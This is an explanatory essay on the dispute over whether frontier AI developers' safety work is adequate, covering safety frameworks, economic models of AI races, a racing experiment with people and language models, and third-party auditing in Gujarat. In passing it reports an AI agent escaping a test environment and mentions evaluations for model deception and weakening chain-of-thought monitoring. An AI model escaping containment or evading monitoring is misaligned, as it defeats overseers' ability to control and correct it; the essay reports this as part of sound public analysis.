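# The dispute over whether AI developers' safety work is adequate

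## What developers claim and what critics dispute

AI safety work is the research, testing and safeguards that companies use to try to keep their AI systems from causing serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable systems say publicly that these systems could become catastrophically dangerous and that they manage the danger carefully. Critics doubt this, for reasons that sometimes conflict. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover part of the work, but much of it still depends on public promises that no law enforces, so outsiders have to judge for themselves how far to believe the companies.

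A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, lists four leading ones in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, also graded Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in an edition of its safety index announced by Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Anthropic, whose founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, has a particular stake in the dispute. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), it has long pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading companies.

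### What the safety work consists of

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A developer might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the person operating it. Safeguards reduce the risk from a model. These measures are training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring it after release and securing it against theft. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking safeguards in layers, as aerospace and nuclear engineers do, so that an accident would happen only if every layer failed.

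A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's policy originally implied a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards were not in place. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

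Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes what it calls Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which it gives its overall judgement of the risk and its reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems aim to do the right thing by human standards, and to find out whether this has worked. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes two main approaches. Developers can reward a model in training when its actions fit written principles. This is effective in the average case, but it depends on the model applying what it learned to situations that training didn't cover. Developers can also draw on well-behaved patterns that the model has already learned from its training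 text, but further training on very hard objectives can distort these patterns. Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this check less as models improve.

Finally, outside organisations called external evaluators test developers' models or review their safety claims. METR, a research nonprofit, is a prominent example. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's who check whether the company keeps its commitments and report incidents.

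### The developers' case

The strongest case for a careful company building frontier AI starts from the premise that many actors can build powerful AI, so one company could not prevent it by abstaining but could change how its development goes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed. Amodei writes that a criminal's ability to use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards around it, and that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk from the whole industry's models, including its own.

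Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which competitors can copy published safety methods and have a reason to match responsible practices, because those practices attract talented staff. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

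Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave another reason for working at the frontier. It argued that some dangers may arise only in models of near-human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need such models to study either. The company allowed that alignment might be easy, take a very large effort, or be essentially impossible. If it turned out to be impossible, Anthropic saw its job as proving this and warning the world so that it could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

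OpenAI puts more weight on gradual release, arguing that society adapts best when each new system is only slightly stronger than the last. Its leaders have also made conditional promises. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman, the chief executive, argues that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough). On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) than surrender human control in building it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did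 not.

The companies also openly acknowledge what they cannot yet do. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. The companies' output is therefore not pure reassurance, and critics draw some of their best material from these admissions.

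### Four criticisms

Some critics accept that the work is sincere but think it falls far short of what the danger requires. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Cumming quotes, wants developers to prove that they can hold the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he cites for nuclear reactors. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and could be badly wrong,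 but 10% spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit.

Critics also argue that competition and profit override safety when they conflict with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. According to Olson, observers at the time expected the company to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Karpf also doubts the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but governments require banks to have those supervisors. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a note on the company's 2023 statement,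 argues that founders, funders and employees all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. Amodei responds that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points, which outsiders can check case by case.

Other critics focus on the harm AI already does. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, also in Cumming's announcement, says chatbots surveil their users, encourage children to kill themselves and produce psychosis in long-term users, while the public is told not to worry. Critics whom Olson describes but does not name go further, saying that safety work dwells too much on the end of the world. Maharaj does not blame the problems she describes on that preoccupation. OpenAI's own list of dangers includes scams, surveillance and inequality, so the dispute is mostly about where developers direct their effort.

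The last criticism is that talk of danger serves the companies. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its leading firms. On this view, a slowdown negotiated by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Warnings that a product might overpower humanity can also work as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. A related charge is safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work, or exaggerating it, to improve a company's reputation. These criticisms can hold even if developers are acting in good faith. The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and added that his proposals would be good for his business in the long run.

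People often combine these complaints, but some of them conflict. If the companies invented the danger to sell products, their safety work cannot be inadequate to address it. Russell wants much more effort on keeping control of future systems, while critics of the focus on catastrophe want more attention on people whom chatbots are hurting now. Karpf and Sacks both distrust rules that Anthropic helps to write, but Karpf wants the government to enforce stricter ones and Sacks opposes the push for them. Other complaints reinforce each other. Coxon linked the first and second criticisms by complaining that the safety work is inadequate for the competitive pressure around it.

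Hubinger's statement supports Russell's criticism but is hard to reconcile with another critic's claim that the warnings are marketing, because a company gains little when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan.

### Telling care from the appearance of care

Imagine two developers. One manages risk because it wants the risk to fall, and the other only wants to look as if it does. An observation helps to tell them apart to the extent that the careful developer is likelier to produce it. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

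odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The rule bears on motives and priorities, so it applies mainly to the charges that profit overrides safety and that the warnings are self-serving. Russell could be certain that a developer was careful and still think its safeguards hopeless. Answering him requires evidence on whether the safeguards work.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer would publish a safety policy 95% of the time, and a careless one would do so 85% of the time because a policy is easy to write and looks good. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so a published policy raises the observer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose the developer instead delays a valuable product over a safety concern,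 which a careful developer would do 50% of the time and a careless one 10%. The ratio is 5, and confidence rises from 50% to about 83%. The delay is a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for a developer that did not mean what it said.

Missing evidence also changes the estimate. With the same invented numbers, the probability that a developer is careful drops to 25% if it publishes no policy, because almost every careful developer would have published one. The probability drops only to about 36% for a developer that never delays anything, because half of careful developers would not have delayed anything either.

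An observer's conclusion also depends on their starting point. One who begins at 10% moves only to 11% on seeing the policy, but to about 36% on seeing the delay. Karpf describes something similar in the reception of Amodei's essay, which either kind of developer could have written. Readers who already trusted Amodei saw responsible leadership in it, while those who considered him a huckster saw more hucksterism.

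Much real safety work is ambiguous in the same way, because a company that cared only about sales would still want a model that does what its customers ask. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment research matters commercially as well as for safety. Anthropic has acknowledged that training models on human feedback, one of the field's central methods, also generates economic value.

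Even costly signals become weaker evidence once companies know that people are looking for them. If a developer that only wants to look careful learned to accept delays 30% of the time, an observer who started at even odds would be about 63% confident after a delay that the developer was careful, rather than 83%. Both leading companies have reported delays. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks. How much these delays count as evidence depends on how likely a company that cared only about its image would have been to do the same, with the public already alarmed and a share offering to protect.

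## What economic models say about safety under competition

A company can care about safety and still do too little, because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a new model would cost a developer $1 billion and halve a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. On average the delay saves society $2.5 billion, well over its cost. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, even if courts take everything it owns. The same cut in risk is worth only $0.5 billion to its owners, so they skip the delay.

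Developers would accept the delay if they stood to lose at least $200 billion. The largest are worth more than that, but their size helps only if they would have to pay for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If victims had a one in ten chance of proving who was responsible, even a $2 trillion company would value the delay at only $250 million.

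The gap is wider for catastrophes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, far more than any AI company could lose.

All of this can happen without a competitor. When there is one, a developer that delays can also lose its place in the market, and the delay improves safety less because the rival's model may cause the accident anyway.

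### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, for enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

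Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one race out of n, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on trimming until the cost catches up with the gain, at

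s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Both would be better off if both chose complete safety, since each would still win half the races, without any disasters. But a team that chooses complete safety alone wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

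The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. With μ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
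| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually mean more danger. Danger also rises when teams know more about capabilities, because they can better judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability makes up for weakness by cutting safety. With two teams and full enmity, each sets its safety level, s, at half its capability. When everyone knows everything, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so a team that leads by 0.1 chooses s = 0.1. Extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

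These results depend on the assumption that skimping on safety helps a team win. When μ is large, skill decides the winner and skimping gains little. For example, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety once μ reaches 2. The model also allows only one winner, and teams choose their safety level once, with no chance to respond to each other. It leaves out harm to outsiders, so the disasters in it result from rivalry alone.

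### How strong the pressure is, and whether rivals can resist it

Four models from 2026 add detail. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safety a developer must get in return before it will accept one more month of delay. Developers in this model decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all of them, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. With N developers, each requires a month of delay to reduce the total hazard by at least

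N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. Hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. For three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.50 arises because the hazard is shared, and each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. A common rule that slowed everyone equally would leave the contest unchanged, so the industry would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

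Gan then models the developers' progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow the shared rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

These figures illustrate a scenario and do not measure the industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to account for whatever the other two forces left unexplained. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the forces. If the racing risk is 25%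 instead, the contest's share drops to 44%, and the shared hazard explains more. If the racing risk is below about 12%, discounting and shared hazard alone push developers past the assumed speed. The finding that commercial rivalry accounts for most of the added risk therefore holds only if the technology is very dangerous.

In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the developers respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because they earn nothing from serving customers and so lose no revenue when they move computing power into research. Even so, competition can cancel part of the benefit of a large and sincere safety budget.

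Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental work at or above human level. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, the firm may as well take part and hope to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the danger when there are few firms and increases it when there are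 many.

This could explain why executives warn about a technology they are spending billions to build. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may ask for industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm can therefore call for regulation without attempting regulatory capture, though the call doesn't prove public spirit, since the firms in the model want rules for their own benefit.

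Purely selfish companies can sometimes hold back without any rules. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on where the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, falls relative to two cutoffs:

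lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

When danger is below the lower cutoff, both firms race. Above the upper cutoff, always racing, whatever the rival does, no longer benefits a firm, and the firms can keep pace with safety research, which the paper calls pacing. Between the cutoffs, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a danger of 0.9, the leading firm's payoff is 0.3448 if it races against a rival that always races and 0.3396 if it holds back until the rival catches up. The leader races because doing so raises its payoff by about 1.5%, although both firms would get higher payoffs by pacing together.

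Restraint is easier when firms are patient and safety research advances quickly. It would also be easier if firms counted society's losses along with their own, a possibility Fudenberg and Koh leave out. Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, pacing lasts at intermediate levels of danger only when the delay before discovery is short.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge of rivals adds danger, whereas in this model it makes restraint possible. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, while the firms in this model watch each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. AI developers are closer to the second case because they release new systems every few months, though outsiders see little of what they build internally.

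In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome also depends on how much firms trust each other. A firm that stops can never restart, and each suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster is certain. If it is high, two rational firms will almost surely stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse by tempting each firm to wait until the other has stopped. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

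These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. The assumption matters most for the hopeful results, because a company holds back out of fear for its own future only if it believes the danger is high.

### When the market rewards safety

The models mostly treat safety as a cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the time and computing power that precautions take away from development. But some safety work improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact. Hallucinations keep banks and other cautious customers from using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. Fierce competition should therefore lead developers to spend heavily on preventing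 accidents of this kind.

In the earlier example, delaying the release would leave the developer $0.5 billion worse off. If a record of careful releases brought in $0.6 billion of extra business, the developer would delay, and society would get its $2.5 billion of benefit even if the company cared only about profit. This works only if customers can notice the difference in safety and would themselves suffer the failures that the delay prevents. A bank would notice a chatbot that invents account balances and has good reason to pay for one that doesn't, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

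Liability could cover harm to strangers if victims can trace the harm, courts hold the developer responsible, and the developer or its insurer can pay. It works best for damage that is large enough to sue over but small compared with the company's resources. It fails for the worst catastrophes because there may be nobody left to sue. The insurance paper argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

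Reputation is a weaker check on companies than it may seem. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's management played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still among the largest companies in their industries. These examples show that a large manufacturer can survive a deadly scandal, though not that cutting corners is usually profitable. Reputation restrains a developer when failures come to light quickly and customers can easily switch to a rival.

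Market forces can therefore be enough to guard against frequent, visible failures that hurt paying customers. They are weakest against rare disasters that harm outsiders, the kind that frontier developers themselves describe as most serious.

### The argument for staying in the race

Amodei relies on a version of the argument that careless developers will lead if careful ones stop, and Anthropic used it to justify revising its safety policy. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

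The argument holds only if other developers will build comparable AI soon, whatever the careful one does. The careful developer must also make the outcome safer, because its own system leads or because rivals adopt its methods. It must do this without speeding up the others so much that the benefit disappears, and it must stay careful while competing with them.

Critics mainly dispute the premise about speed, and the models give them some support. In Gan's calculations, adding a third developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. This comparison assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers, but the risk also rises with each added developer when Gan drops that assumption. Because Gan's developers are identical, the model cannot show any benefit from having one that is more careful than the others.

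A rough calculation with invented numbers can include that benefit. Suppose that without the careful developer, a careless one would lead and would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The careful developer has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead, and if it does, the risk is 5%. If the careless developers behave as before, its entry lowers the overall risk to 15%. But its entry may push them to hurry, and if their risk rises above 27.5%, the world would have been safer without it. If competition also lowers the careful developer's own standards, so that its risk becomes 15%, the break-even point falls to 22.5%. If rivals instead copy its safeguards and their risk falls to 15%, the overall risk drops below 12%.

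The models also disagree about how far one developer can slow the others by example. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint. But if one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power, which achieves 27% of what a common rule would. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, which counts against the claim that stopping alone would accomplish nothing. The developer that stops, however, gives up most of its chance at the prize.

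Other critics question whether the rivals are as determined to race as the argument assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show that the case for racing treats AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that racing is less rewarding than it looks and makes opponents more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. If the danger is great enough that each side would rather stop if the other does, they face an assurance problem, which evidence of each other's restraint can solve. Such evidence is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by racing.

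The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no AI developer is careful enough. It describes even the more cautious companies as reckless, and says observers forgive Anthropic's changes to its commitments because they compare it with worse companies. It also says that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slower pace partly meets that standard.

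Karpf observes that Anthropic is now winning the race it warns about. Keeping careless rivals from leading justifies staying close to the front, but it is a weaker reason to push the frontier forward. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader can reduce it immediately by slowing down, until its rival catches up.

Defenders of staying in the race are right only if rivals are close behind and a careful developer would do little to change their behavior by dropping out. The careful developer's methods must also be clearly safer than its rivals' and spread faster than its participation speeds up the race. Critics are right if the careful developer is a major reason its rivals move as fast as they do, if its systems are hardly safer than theirs, or if nobody can yet build such systems safely, since it then matters little who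 leads.

Making the argument is poor evidence that a developer cares about safety, since the selfish firms that Dziuda describes have their own reason to stay in the race. A developer that meant the argument would also want to make stopping possible. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that it expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that it would help build the systems needed to check. The same week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Anthropic does not have to act on its promise until those checks exist, so its work on building them is better evidence of care than the promise.

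## Experiments on racing, and how self-policing worked in other industries

Models of AI races assume that competitors weigh their interests and react to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by paying them to play one. The Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI developers on safety, helped fund the work. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting for an imaginary company, and in every round both chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development.

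### How the game worked

In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose the safe option and 2 units if both chose the unsafe one. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

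Cutting corners could cost a winner everything. Winners, including tied ones, lost all their earnings from the race with a probability of

maximum risk × share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development

The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds, no matter how many unsafe choices they had made.

Suppose that a race with a maximum risk of 60% lasts nine rounds. Player A makes two unsafe choices and then plays safe. Player B plays safe for four rounds, is still a step behind, and makes three unsafe choices before returning to safety. B finishes with 10.5 steps to A's 10. With the prize, B has 112.4 units, but B chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds and so has a 20% chance of losing everything. On average, B can expect about 90 units. A keeps 10.6. If both had played safe throughout,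 they would have tied and each kept 59 units for certain.

The researchers' formulas give these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

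With a 10% maximum, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. With the higher maximums, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, safe or unsafe. But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds, which makes safety fragile. A single unsafe round is enough to win a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe. With a 60% maximum, that round raises the player's average earnings from 59 units to about 103.

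### What the players did

After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting any data: that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how often they chose unsafe development. They added the 10% group later.

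They then searched the data for what did predict unsafe choices, and the clearest predictor was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it as after the rival had played safe.

They also found that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, which is the result in the paper's title. In the most detailed analysis, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, if both players had chosen safety in the previous round. This result is much less secure than the one about the rival's last move, because it only just reached statistical significance and lost it when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who trailed tended to be less likely to make another. This may be because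 unsafe choices put players in the lead, so the leaders included many people who were inclined to take risks anyway.

The rules also encouraged trailing players to take risks. Since only a winner could suffer a setback, a trailing player who never caught up lost nothing by choosing unsafe development. In reality, an AI company in third place can still cause an accident.

### Language models in the same race

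In August 2026 a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

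These figures don't measure how careful the developers are. Two models from the same company differed by 37 percentage points, and a sentence of instructions could change a model's behaviour completely. When the researchers described the imaginary company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also questioned an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not test the other models this way, so nobody knows how well those models understood the game.

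The two OpenAI models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players and no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it trailed, as the human players tended to. It chose unsafe development in 20% of its decisions when it led and 33% when it was last. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose unsafe development 84% of the time when it led and 87% when it was last.

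### What such games reveal about companies

Both sides of the AI dispute rely on the idea that rivals copy each other, and the human experiment lends it some support. Amodei's "race to the top" works only if competitors imitate caution, while critics who fear a race to the bottom assume that competitors imitate haste. The players' choices fit both. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they observed an association and cannot say whether one player's move caused the next. Players also saw each of their rival's choices immediately, whereas AI developers can hide much of what they do, including how thoroughly they test a model that only their own staff use.

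The failed prediction about gambling suggests that people who dislike risk cut corners about as often as people who enjoy it. If so, a company's unsafe choices in a race are weak evidence of its leaders' values. This fits the criticism that competition can override sincere concern, but doesn't prove it, because every participant had a rival. Measuring the effect of competition would have required a comparison group who developed the technology alone.

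The game also leaves out most of what makes AI risk a public problem. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt people who had no part in the decision. Players could not talk, make agreements or call for regulation, and they had no staff who might resign in protest. People may also treat a £2 prize differently from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Industries that have tried to police themselves provide better evidence on real businesses.

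### Auditors who depend on the plants they inspect

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the most polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Auditors measured each plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

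Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. In one group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

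Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the dishonesty came largely from the old system rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

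Plants under the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants appear to have made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

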